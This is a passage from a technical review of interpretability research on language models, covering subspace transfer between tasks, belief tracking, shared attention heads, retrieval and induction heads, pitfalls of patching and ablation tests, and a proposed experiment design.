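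A failed transfer can also be misleading. Juan and colleagues had Gemma4-12B solve additions and subtractions presented as text or as an image. For each combination of operation and format, they learned 22 directions that control the answer. Directions learned on one format recovered only part of the effect on the other, with an average of 53.2 per cent when the operation stayed the same.

The researchers then fitted a rotation and a single scaling factor to map one set of directions onto the other. On new problems, this raised the average to 91.4 per cent, while a random rotation did not help. The two codes have nearly the same internal structure but lie along different directions. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) also reports that transfer between domains improved after the subspaces were aligned.

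The text and image codes are similar but not interchangeable. A head that reads the text code can't read the image code equally well unless the model itself converts one into the other. Whether the codes count as shared depends on how much conversion is allowed, so it is best to report the result both with and without conversion.

Juan and colleagues also tested whether their directions did more than prepare the next word. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so they separated the 9 directions that the output layer uses to choose a digit from the other 13. When two numbers had the same first digit, swapping only those 13 directions left that digit intact and produced the other number's second digit in 77.6 per cent of cases. The 13 directions therefore carry information about a digit the model has not yet written. A similar split would help with the colour experiments, where the main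 concern is the shared answer words.

### The colour a model reports and the colour it uses

Even within one prompt, a fact may have more than one code. Steele and colleagues added a sorting rule that assigns blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. They learned one set of directions to change the colour the model reports and another to change the person it chooses.

| Model | Directions learned on | Reported colour changes | Chosen person changes |
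|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | colour | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | person | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Falcon3-3B | colour | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Falcon3-3B | person | 0.29 | 1.00 |

In Qwen, the patched model could report a new colour and still assign the object according to the old one. This separation was much less clean in Falcon3. Pythia could not follow the rule, so the test was uninformative for that model.

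One answer is also a colour and the other a name, and this difference alone could lead DAS to different directions. Two codes can look more alike than they are when the tasks share answer words, or less alike when they don't, so a test of transfer between stories and lists would have to control for both effects.

### A value slot and a router

A companion paper, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), examines beliefs more closely. A typical prompt says "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and continues with either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is".

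One subspace, the value slot, is at the word for the colour and holds that colour. Another, the router, is at the end of the question and determines whether the model gives the believed colour or the real one.

Directions for the slot transferred almost completely between tasks. Directions learned on questions about belief had 89 to 95 per cent as much control over questions about reality, compared with 3 per cent for random directions. In OLMo-2-7B, transfer from reality to belief questions was slightly lower, at 85 per cent.

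The word "blue" is the same in both sentences, so directions that held only the word's identity would also transfer, which makes this result less surprising. The more informative finding is that the slot doesn't determine whether a colour is believed or real, even though that information is present at the same word. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear classifier identified with perfect accuracy which of the two sentences the colour word's vector came from.

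To find the router, the researchers transplanted part of the final token's vector from a prompt about another object in another colour. As in the test with coffee, beer and tea, the model's answer shows what the transplanted part contains. The model should name the other object's colour if that part holds a colour, or the colour Anna believes the cup to be if it selects belief over reality. The model named the colour Anna believes the cup to be in every case, and the equivalent test for reality gave an equally clear result.

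The models use separate routers for belief and reality. Using one router's directions for the other task recovered at most 16 per cent of the effect in the main Qwen, Mistral and OLMo-2 models, below the 30 per cent limit the researchers had set before running Mistral and OLMo-2. In OLMo-2, removing the belief router from an otherwise normal run lowered accuracy on belief questions from 96 per cent to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The model therefore needs the belief router's directions even when nothing is transplanted.

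Both papers are July 2026 preprints that rely on a small set of sentence patterns. The companion paper used models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication or criticism of either paper as of early October 2026.

### Stated and inferred beliefs

A text can state a belief or imply it. In one of the companion paper's examples, Anna paints a cup blue and Ben paints it red, but Carol sees only Anna paint it. Carol should therefore think the cup is blue, although this is never stated.

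Stated and inferred beliefs seem to end up in largely the same slot. In the base models, directions learned on one kind of belief also controlled the other, with 74 to 97 per cent of their original effect. Transfer was more uneven in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at 47 per cent from stated to inferred beliefs and 89 per cent the other way.

The model seems to fill the slot differently for stated and inferred beliefs. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the model's answer about her inferred belief in about 99 per cent of cases. Adding a sentence about what a character saw left at least 95 per cent of answers about stated beliefs unchanged. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model writes a stated belief directly into the slot but reaches an inferred one through the visibility lookback that Prakash and colleagues described.

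If the codes are interchangeable between tasks, a model can attribute a belief without a lookback, and a successful transfer doesn't show that both tasks use one. The codes for stated and inferred beliefs are largely interchangeable, yet only the inferred belief involves a visibility lookback. Transfer shows that the codes are similar where the researcher patches them, but not how the model produced them.

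The evidence that inferred beliefs use a lookback is indirect. Whatever method a model uses, it has to change its answer when Carol sees a different painter if it is to solve the task. Steele and colleagues acknowledge that they have not located the circuit for this step. Writing a stated belief directly into the slot also doesn't rule out a later lookback, since the model still has to retrieve the colour when the question arrives.

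### Is the router a lookback pointer?

The router is much like a pointer, since it is at the end of the question and its content determines which of two earlier values the model gives. The paper on paintings and other contexts cites its companion as showing that the router and the lookback are "two stages of one mechanism". But the companion paper says only that the router may be close to a pointer, and that a test on queries and keys is needed before the two can be treated as the same thing.

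This caution is justified because a pointer acts through an attention head's query, while replacing part of the residual stream affects everything that later layers compute from it, including values and MLPs. The model might fetch both colours to the final token and use the router to choose between them there, rather than to look one up. This is a realistic alternative because both colours appear in the final token's output scores in the painting experiments.

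*The Lookback Mechanism*, a note on Steele's website, states that each experiment tests only one stage. Swapping codes tests the address, blocking heads tests the retrieval, and patching the pointer tests whether the model follows it.

A researcher could test the router by repeating Oh and Demberg's experiment with swapped boxes while changing the router's directions in the queries at the final token, the matching information in the keys at the colour words, or both. The information the classifier found at the colour word is an obvious candidate for the address. Applying the two-sided test from the belief stories to the words "Anna believes" would then show whether the pointer and the address come from one source, as the narrow definition requires.

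Even a clear result would apply only to a narrow range of tasks. The prompts about paintings, beliefs and hypotheticals differ by a phrase and have the same possible answers, so they are more like variants of one task than like separate tasks involving stories, lists and boxes. A more direct test would be to learn the answer pointer's subspace on the belief stories in Llama-3-70B and apply it, unchanged, to objects in boxes. Directions learned on an unrelated task with the same answer words could serve as the control. Transfer is far from certain, because the subspace differed even between the two sets of belief stories that Prakash and colleagues used.

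## Do the same attention heads serve different tasks?

Even if the answer pointer from the belief stories also worked on texts about boxes, different attention heads might read it in the two tasks. Researchers can test for shared heads by finding the important heads in each task separately and counting how many are in both sets. They can also ablate the heads found in one task and see which other tasks the model does worse on. Counting takes little work once both searches are done, but it can't show that either task depends on the shared heads. Ablation can show this, but it misses some dependencies because other heads may compensate for the ablated ones.

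### How much overlap to expect by chance

If two searches picked $a$ and $b$ heads at random from a model with $N$ heads, the two sets would share $ab/N$ heads on average. For two sets of 20 among 1,024 heads, that is

$$\frac{20 \times 20}{1024} \approx 0.39.$$

Random sets of this size share three or more heads only about 0.6% of the time, so even a small overlap can be hard to explain by chance.

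The formula assumes that every head is equally likely to be picked, but searches often favour the same layers. If both sets came from the same eight layers of 32 heads each, they would share 1.6 heads on average. For this reason, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) also uses a baseline that accounts for layers when it compares the heads involved in lying with those involved in agreeing with a user's mistakes.

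Many papers report the Jaccard overlap, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of 20 with 10 heads in common share half their heads but have a Jaccard overlap of only 0.33. *Translation Heads* (2026) compares the top 5 per cent of heads for two parts of translation, choosing the output language and carrying the meaning. It reports an overlap typically below 0.2 and concludes that the sets are mostly disjoint. At 0.2, however, the sets would still share a third of their heads, whereas random sets of the same size would share a twentieth on average.

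We shouldn't expect an overlap of 1 even when the mechanism is the same. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits on several variants of one task, such as differently worded versions. The average Jaccard overlap between the circuits' most important connections was only 0.30 to 0.66.

The result also depends on the size of the parts being compared. When *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared whole components in the Gemma-2 models, one search method gave overlaps of 0.62 to 1.00 between the circuits of any two tasks, and a Boolean logic task and a task about people's names had identical circuits. When the paper compared individual neurons, the overlap was at most 0.19 in any model, except between two closely related sets of exam questions. Large components may appear in many circuits simply because each does many things.

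An attention head used in two tasks may do a different job in each. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that heads selected on symbolic prompts also influenced answers to prompts in ordinary language. But both tasks required a yes or a no, so the heads might have helped produce that answer rather than process the evidence. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* uses a stricter test, in which a shared head must rank highly in both tasks and push the residual stream in a similar direction in each.

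### Repairing one task with another's circuit

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared which of GPT-2 medium's 384 attention heads are used in two tasks and what roles they play. In the first task, the model reads that Matthew and Robert had fun at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and it should complete the sentence with "Matthew". *Interpretability in the Wild* had already described the circuit for this task in a smaller GPT-2. In the second task, Colored Objects, the prompt mentions three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

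In path patching experiments, both circuits began with heads that detect a repeated word ("Robert" or "pencil") and ended with "mover heads" that copy a word into the answer. The middle step differs. In the name task, inhibition heads reduce the mover heads' attention to Robert. In the colour task, other heads pass them information about which object the question is about.

The circuits for the name task and the colour task shared 25 of 32 attention heads, or 78 per cent. The 32 seem to be all the heads in either circuit, since four heads were only in the name circuit and three were only in the colour circuit. Two randomly chosen sets of heads, of the same sizes as the circuits, would share about two heads.

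This overlap is probably not typical, because Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task after noticing that it seemed to need a similar strategy to the name task. They also tested two less similar tasks. The circuit for giving a later year than the one in the text had 18 components, of which only four were in the colour circuit and three in the name circuit. The circuit for naming a country's capital had 16 components, of which four were in both.

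Those four were among the seven mover heads in the capitals circuit. The prompt doesn't contain the word "Paris", so the model must get it from its weights, but it still uses some of the same heads to bring the word to the answer.

The strongest evidence for reuse came from an intervention on the colour task. GPT-2 medium always named one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all three colours, including the correct one. Merullo and colleagues forced these three heads to attend equally to the two wrong colours, and did the same with a fourth head, which lowers the score of whatever word it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, and no previously correct answer became wrong.

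The researchers used the correct answer to decide where the heads should attend, so the rise in accuracy alone isn't surprising. But changing only the three inhibition heads still raised accuracy to 81.5 per cent, and the mover heads changed as expected from the name circuit. They attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled. The connection between the two groups of heads therefore works in the colour task too, although the model doesn't normally use it well there.

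The overlap was smaller in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the strongest direct effect on the answer in each task. Five were the same in GPT-2 large, and none were the same in GPT-2 XL. But five of the ten heads from the name task in GPT-2 XL had the same function when the model did the colour task. So the tasks may still share an algorithm in the largest model, but the evidence that they rely on the same heads is much weaker.

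### Retrieval heads in long texts

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that copy information from long texts. They hid a short sentence, the "needle", in an unrelated text of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and asked the model about it. They counted a head as copying a token if the token it attended to most was in the needle and matched the one the model was writing. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies, averaged over about 600 tests.

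Only 3 to 6 per cent of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a "retrieval head". Further training barely changed the scores, which correlated above 0.8 between base models and the versions derived from them. The correlation between model families was below 0.1, but this is weak evidence that the families differ, since head numbers are arbitrary.

When the researchers masked the 50 highest-scoring heads, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50 per cent. Masking random heads lowered the scores much less. In one example, the needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, and the masked model produced a fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge instead.

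Wu and colleagues then tested other abilities in Mistral-7B-Instruct. Masking retrieval heads lowered scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1 per cent. It also significantly impaired the model's performance on exam questions, maths problems and questions that combine several facts when the model wrote out its steps before answering, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Masking had little effect when the model answered the same kinds of question directly.

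Wu and colleagues suggest that direct answers come mainly from knowledge stored in the weights, whereas a model that writes out its reasoning has to refer back to the question and to earlier steps. This explanation makes sense for factual questions, but a maths problem contains numbers that can't already be in the weights. Either other heads supplied those numbers, or the model solved so few problems without written steps that its score could not fall much.

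### Heads that find an answer without copying it

The retrieval score counts only literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score may therefore miss heads that retrieve by meaning. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) describe a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" but writes "Yuki", the name that answers the question. The score doesn't count this as retrieval because the attended text and the answer differ.

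They instead measure how much a head raises the score of the correct answer $y$ by reading from token $s$:

$$\phi_s = \alpha_{t \to s}\; u_y \cdot W_O v_s.$$

Here $\alpha_{t \to s}$ is the attention weight, $W_O v_s$ is what the head would write if it attended only to $s$, and $u_y$ is the direction that the output layer uses to score $y$. The head's score is the sum of these values over the needle, minus the average sum over other stretches of text of the same length. A head that attends strongly but writes nothing useful scores near zero.

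In a test of the method, ablating its top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B lowered the model's score from 0.401 to 0.000 on questions whose answers require understanding the needle. A score of 1 is a perfect match with the reference answer. Ablating 50 heads chosen by literal copying lowered the score only to 0.292.

Ablating heads that raise the correct answer's score could lower performance wherever those heads read from. Gema and colleagues therefore also ablated heads that contribute to the answer mainly by reading elsewhere in the text. Performance stayed close to normal, so where the heads read from matters.

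Ablating the top 50 heads also impaired performance on tasks not used to find them. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on stories in which objects move from place to place. Factual recall and simple arithmetic stayed close to normal, though the sums were simpler than the maths problems in Wu and colleagues' tests. These results support their distinction between retrieving information and recalling facts.

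The pattern was less consistent in the other models. In five of the six models tested, ablating the same heads also impaired literal copying, though less than retrieval by meaning. For questions that combine facts, ablating the heads chosen by literal copying did more damage in the two Gemma models and OLMo. The two methods seem to find partly different sets of heads, and some tasks need both sets.

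Retrieval may also differ between reading many items at once and fetching a single one. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) scores heads for reading many items when a model answers immediately, and separately for fetching single items when it reasons step by step. Ablating the heads that scored highest for fetching single items made the model worse at writing the next item in its reasoning.

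### Learning a task from examples

Language models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt. For instance, a model shown ten pairs of opposites will give the opposite of a new word. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads are largely responsible for this in-context learning. Later work instead proposed function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task itself, such as "give the opposite".

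Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over normal prompts for a task, inserted this average into prompts with shuffled example answers, and measured how much it helped the model give the correct answer.

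The top 2 per cent of heads for induction and the top 2 per cent for function vectors had no overlap in seven models and an overlap of 5 to 15 per cent in the other five. Zero overlap is weak evidence that the two functions exclude each other, because two random sets of 20 among 1,024 heads share none about two-thirds of the time. The two scores were in fact related, with the top function-vector heads in most models ranking at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

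Removing induction heads can also remove some function-vector heads, which complicates ablation. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations while sparing the top 2 per cent of the other type. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then harmed learning from examples about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still harmed it considerably. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

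The earlier studies had partly measured a different ability. Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model benefits from a longer context by comparing how well it predicts the 500th and 50th tokens of a text. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the larger models. "In-context learning" can thus refer to two abilities that depend on different heads, and a claim about what underlies in-context reasoning in general might hold for only one of them.

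Several function-vector heads began as induction heads and gradually lost that behaviour during training, but Yin and Steinhardt never observed a function-vector head turning into an induction head.

### Copying words and copying meanings

Feucht and colleagues found the clearest separation between types of retrieval. They ablated two kinds of copying heads in turn: token heads, which copy one token at a time, and concept heads, which copy whole words. The top token heads and top concept heads overlapped little, and a head's scores for the two kinds of copying were uncorrelated.

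In the tests, Llama-2-7B read a list of ten words and then had to copy it or write a matching list, such as translations of the words.

| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | little change | fails |
| Copy English words | little change | little change |
| Translate words | impaired | little change |
| Give synonyms or opposites | impaired | little change |

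This is a double dissociation, meaning each ablation damages an ability that the other leaves intact. We would not expect this pattern if one set of heads did all the copying, or if one kind of ablation were more harmful overall. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B gave similar results, though the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia.

The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can copy them by token or by meaning. When the researchers removed 32 token heads, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy exactly. Llama-3-8B rewrote a loop in a piece of code as a different construction that did the same thing.

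Feucht and colleagues also found that the top concept head was the top function-vector head in both Llama models. But the two groups as a whole had different effects when the researchers moved their outputs between translation prompts. Moving the outputs of concept heads from a Spanish–Italian prompt to a Japanese–Chinese one changed which word the model translated, but the model still answered in Chinese. Moving the outputs of function-vector heads changed the output language and left the meaning the same.

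### A census of one model's heads

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) recorded where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend while the model reads 2,048-token passages from four novels. Studies that search for one type of head can instead give the impression that each head has a single job. About 60 per cent of all attention went to "sinks", such as the first token, where a head can put its attention when it has nothing to retrieve. The rest was divided as follows.

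| Where the attention goes | Share |
|---|---|
| The current token and the 64 before it | 52.5% |
| Content words further back | 18.4% |
| Commas, articles and similar tokens further back | 17.3% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, matching quotation marks and the like | 5.8% |
| The token after an earlier match (induction) | 3.4% |
| An earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5% |

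Induction accounts for only a small share of attention, but rare attention can still be important. The census also classifies attention only by where it lands, so a lookback that fetches "tea" would be classified the same way as any other reading of that word.

Most heads do several of these things. Oskin divided attention into finer categories than those in the table, and in the median head the largest category received only 23 per cent of the attention outside the sinks. So two tasks could easily involve the same head for different reasons.

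Some heads stand out consistently. Oskin chose the 16 heads that were best at finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicting the same continuation. Separate searches on two halves of the novels had 13 of the 16 in common, all in layers 15 to 22, whereas chance would give 0.25 heads. When these heads predicted correctly and a simple search for matching phrases did not, the occurrence they found usually had different words before it than the current word did. The heads therefore seem to use the content of the passage as well as exact repetition. Oskin identifies them as the retrieval heads described by Wu and colleagues, but the census included no ablations, so it doesn't show what the model needs them for.

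### One set of heads or several?

The double dissociation is good evidence for several specialised sets of heads. The broad damage in Qwen3-8B is consistent with either one set or several, because some of the 50 heads removed together might serve questions that combine facts while others track moving objects. Ablating smaller groups and comparing the damage to each task would show whether the same heads are responsible for both tasks.

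When tasks share heads, the shared heads don't always perform the same step. In the texts about boxes, mostly the heads for the last steps carried over, while in the image experiments, the heads that find a panel carried over more than those that read it.

Models keep several abilities when their retrieval heads are disabled, including fluent writing, recall of well-known facts and simple arithmetic. Larger models can also learn a task from examples without most of their induction heads, and Llama-3.3-70B could still count matching items in a list when its filter heads were blocked. The known retrieval heads therefore don't underlie everything a model does with a prompt, though other heads could still be performing a lookback in these cases.

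It is still unclear how the lookback heads relate to the heads used in other tasks. Steele and colleagues suggest that the lookback resembles a special case of what retrieval heads do, since both return to the source to read information. But the belief-tracking experiments produced only candidate heads, so there is no tested set of lookback heads to compare with the others. To find one, researchers would need to patch individual heads on the belief stories. They could then ablate the heads in that set while the same model filters lists, tracks boxes and finds facts planted in long texts.

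## How these tests mislead, and a design that guards against it

Finding and ablating a set of lookback heads would settle the question only if the tests involved were reliable. Several of these tests can succeed even when the hypothesis is false, usually because a search has found a way to produce the predicted answer that the model doesn't normally use. Others can miss a mechanism that exists.

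### Maps that fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, give the proof mentioned earlier that, with no limits on the map from activations to the variables of a hypothesis, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for it. The proof has five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
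- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room to place the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions explain why such a map is possible. If every input produces distinct activations, a flexible enough map can identify both prompts from the activations alone. It can then convert the swapped variables into whichever activation leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. The match is perfect even though the map implements the algorithm and the network does not.

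In practice, a network could pass the test without solving the task. Sutter and colleagues used prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person mentioned. With a non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) reached 100 per cent on Pythia models with random weights. For one algorithm in a different task, however, IIA stayed near 50 per cent, probably because the map was too small.

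An untrained copy of the model is a useful control, because a map that works equally well there can't be describing something the model learned. Another control is to test the map on names that weren't used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues did this, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was low.

The usual reply is to allow only linear subspaces. In the largest Pythia model tested, linear maps scored nearly perfectly only once the model was fully trained, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy. Steele and colleagues give the same reply for their colour experiments and add that they would not expect an overfitted map to transfer to other contexts.

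The restriction assumes that the model stores the relevant information linearly, which is not always true. Sutter and colleagues recommend it only where there is reason to believe this assumption. There is some reason to believe it for lookbacks, because a head computes its queries and keys from the residual stream by matrix multiplication, apart from a rescaling step. A pointer that a head matches directly must therefore lie in directions that the head's query matrix can read. This reasoning doesn't apply to information that an MLP has to transform before the head can match it.

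### Dormant pathways

Linear subspaces can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that simply copies a number $x$. Its three hidden units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is

$$0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

Only the third unit carries the number to the output. The first unit is disconnected, meaning its value has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0.

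Suppose that $x$ is 1 in the original run and 5 in the counterfactual run. If we patch along a direction that weights the first two units equally, half of the difference in the first unit is added to each of them. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output of the counterfactual run, even though the patch did not change the third unit, which normally carries the number to the output.

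Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. They learned a direction for the order of the two names and measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the correct name's lead over the other, where 100 per cent means the lead is gone.

| What the patch replaces | Inside the MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
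| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that the relevant later components ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on the disconnected part, and replacing the whole vector slightly helps the correct name. Testing on new prompts would not have exposed the problem, because these results already come from prompts with names, objects, places and templates that the search had not used.

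In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and show that the test can wrongly fail a genuine direction. In the three-unit network, the third unit's direction also contains a part that the output ignores. Without that part, the patch changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is only 20 per cent of the original effect. They also regard patching the MLP direction as a failure to find anything, because it changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases. Makelov and colleagues argue that a large shift from a single component matters even if the answer stays the same, because several components usually contribute to a signal.

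Wu and colleagues are right that removing the ignored part is not a reliable test by itself, but their example doesn't explain why a direction in the MLP had a large effect when the whole MLP had none. Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole vector avoids their objection, since replacing all three units of the small network also gives 5. This comparison wouldn't detect the misleading direction in that network, which gives 5 as well, so it makes sense to use both tests.

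Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to this problem, because everything that earlier layers contribute to the final token passes through it. The subspaces from the belief stories are in the residual stream, which makes the problem less likely but does not rule it out.

### When part of a vector does more than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared learned directions with whole-vector patches in the residual streams of six small models. They learned the directions using Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) with its usual training objective. At 16,489 of 18,221 places, patching the learned direction changed the output significantly more than patching the whole vector did.

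A learned direction can have a larger effect than the whole vector because other parts of the vector can oppose it. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole vector shifts the output by 1 and the learned direction shifts it by 1.2, the remaining directions must shift it by −0.2. Ordinary DAS training rewards a larger effect, so it favours directions that exclude the opposing parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the whole vector's effect, most of the excess disappeared.

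One of their examples is the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it." Replacing the whole vector at "cherished" in layer 10 had 9 per cent of the effect of switching the entire review, while changing the vector only along the learned direction had 86 per cent. The learned direction's effect also fell to 9 per cent when they held all later attention patterns fixed, which showed that it had worked mainly by increasing attention to the word.

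This is a problem for research on lookbacks, because a real pointer also works by changing where a head reads. Holding attention fixed would remove the effect of a real pointer as well as a false one, so this control can't distinguish them. The more useful part of Tanyel and Ayvaz's proposed check is to report the whole vector's effect beside the learned one. If the learned effect is larger, the excess isn't extra evidence about the model. If the whole vector has no effect, the learned effect doesn't show that the model uses that place.

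The beer result in the belief stories passes easily, since it came from whole vectors before any search for a subspace. The transfer between paintings, beliefs and hypotheticals is more open to doubt, because Steele and colleagues trained their directions to make the other colour as probable as possible.

### Backup heads and kinds of ablation

Ablation can fail in the opposite direction, by making a necessary head look unimportant. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues in which later, normally inactive components took over when an earlier one was ablated. They also mention "backup name movers" in GPT-2 small, heads that act somewhat like the ones that normally copy the name.

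Suppose a head adds 3 points to the correct answer's lead, and ablating it causes a backup head to add 2.5. The lead falls by only 0.5, so the first head seems to contribute little. If the researcher holds all later heads at their original outputs, as in path patching, the lead falls by 3. The drop of 0.5 measures how much the model needs the head, while the drop of 3 measures how much the head normally contributes. Ablating both heads together would show whether the model has a third way to reach the answer.

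The result also depends on what replaces the head's output. In another made-up example, a head outputs 9 if the answer is the first item in a list, 10 if it is the second and 11 if it is the third.

- Setting the output to 0 gives later layers a value they never normally receive. This could damage the model even if it doesn't need to know the item's place.
- Replacing the output with its average, 10, removes most of the information about place. But if the answer was always third in the prompts used for the average, the replacement is 11, and the code for "third" remains.
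- Using the output from another prompt inserts a specific wrong place, which may do more harm than having no information.

The same head could therefore seem essential, useful or irrelevant. The choice of measure also matters, because the circuit for swapped boxes kept most of the model's accuracy but much less of the correct answer's lead over other answers.

### Too few prompts, templates and names

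The limit of about 4 per cent on the failure rate in the belief stories comes from a short calculation. If all 80 pairs in a test succeed, the largest failure rate $p$ that is still compatible with this at 95 per cent confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^{80} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/80} \approx 0.037.$$

It would take 299 successes without a failure to bring this limit down to 1 per cent.

The calculation covers only prompts drawn in the same way. If we treat templates as the sample, a thousand stories from one template count as a single observation, and one success is consistent with a failure rate as high as 95 per cent among similar templates. Ten successes out of ten are consistent with a rate as high as 26 per cent. Steele and colleagues wrote four phrasings for each kind of context as a control, but even if all four worked, the failure rate could be as high as 53 per cent. In their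 paper on beliefs, they acknowledge the small set of templates as a limitation.

Names and objects should be chosen with the same care. Makelov and colleagues found that DAS overfits when the training prompts contain few names, so test prompts should use names that don't appear in the training prompts. Each prompt also needs more than two entities, as the belief stories showed.

Testing only prompts that the model gets right can also mislead, because some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses. This matters little if the model answers 95 per cent correctly. But if it chooses between two options and gets 60 per cent right, it could know the answer on 20 per cent of the prompts and guess on the rest, which would make two-thirds of its correct answers lucky guesses. Patching those prompts would make a real mechanism look unreliable. Wrong answers can also be informative, as they were for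 objects removed from boxes. A better design patches both kinds of prompt and reports the results separately.

### A proposed study

The following unpublished proposal combines the methods described so far. It would start with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, where the evidence for lookbacks is most detailed. The model would do four tasks with the same possible answers, so that a shared answer word can't be mistaken for a shared mechanism.

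| Task | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Ann fills a jar with tea, Bob a mug with beer, Carla a cup with milk and Dan a flask with coffee. What does Bob believe the mug contains? | beer |
| Boxes | Box R holds tea, Box S milk, Box T beer and Box U coffee. What does Box U hold? | coffee |
| Filtering | The list is tea, beer, coffee, milk. Which of these comes from cows? | milk |
| Recall | Which drink do people make from roasted beans? | coffee |

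The first three tasks require the model to retrieve something from the prompt. In the fourth, the answer has to come from the weights.

Each task would have 400 prompts, 20 from each of 20 templates. The searches would use separate templates and names. If the mechanism worked in all 20 test templates, the upper limit on the failure rate among similar templates would be 14 per cent. Some prompts should contain a dozen items, because information about order becomes less precise in the middle of longer lists.

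**Testing the algorithm.** In each task, the researcher first patches whole vectors to find the layers where the final token holds a pointer. She then applies the two-sided test from the belief stories. For boxes, she replaces the vectors at the box labels, once with the drink words held fixed and once with them free to change. Filtering should fail this test, because its items don't need an address from the prompt. If it passes, the test is probably too lenient.

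**Testing the code.** The researcher next moves the final token's vector from the belief prompt into the box prompt, at a layer where this vector should hold a pointer in both prompts. The model's new answer depends on what the moved vector contains.

| Content of the moved vector | Answer to the box question |
|---|---|
| The order code "second" | milk |
| The drink itself, or a reference to it | beer |
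| Nothing that the box task can use | coffee |

Replacing beer with juice in the belief prompt distinguishes the two possibilities in the second row, because the patched model should answer "juice" only if the vector encodes the drink itself. Moving the same vector into the recall prompt is a further check. That prompt has no list to search with a pointer, so a shift towards "beer" would mean that the vector encodes the drink.

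The same test on queries and keys shows whether the match depends on the code. Replacing the "fourth" queries with "second" queries from the belief prompt should change the answer to "milk". Swapping the codes for "second" and "fourth" in the keys at the drink words, using codes estimated from belief prompts, should also give "milk". Doing both should restore "coffee". If the model carried the answer forward or read from a rewritten version of the whole state, changing the keys at the drink words would have no effect.

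**Testing the heads.** For each task, the researcher finds the heads that the model needs, ablates them in the other tasks and compares the damage with that from ablating random heads in the same layers. She runs the test twice, once replacing the heads' outputs with averages and once blocking their attention, and counts a result only if both methods agree. The averages should come from prompts in which the answer appears equally often in each position. Ablating the heads in groups reduces the chance that backup heads hide the effect.

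The thresholds should be public before the test prompts are run. Reasonable choices might be:

- For the algorithm, the predicted answer in at least 80 per cent of cases in both versions of the two-sided test.
- For the code, at least 0.7 of the effect that a vector from the destination task has, after subtracting the effect of random directions. A learned direction gets no credit for exceeding the whole vector.
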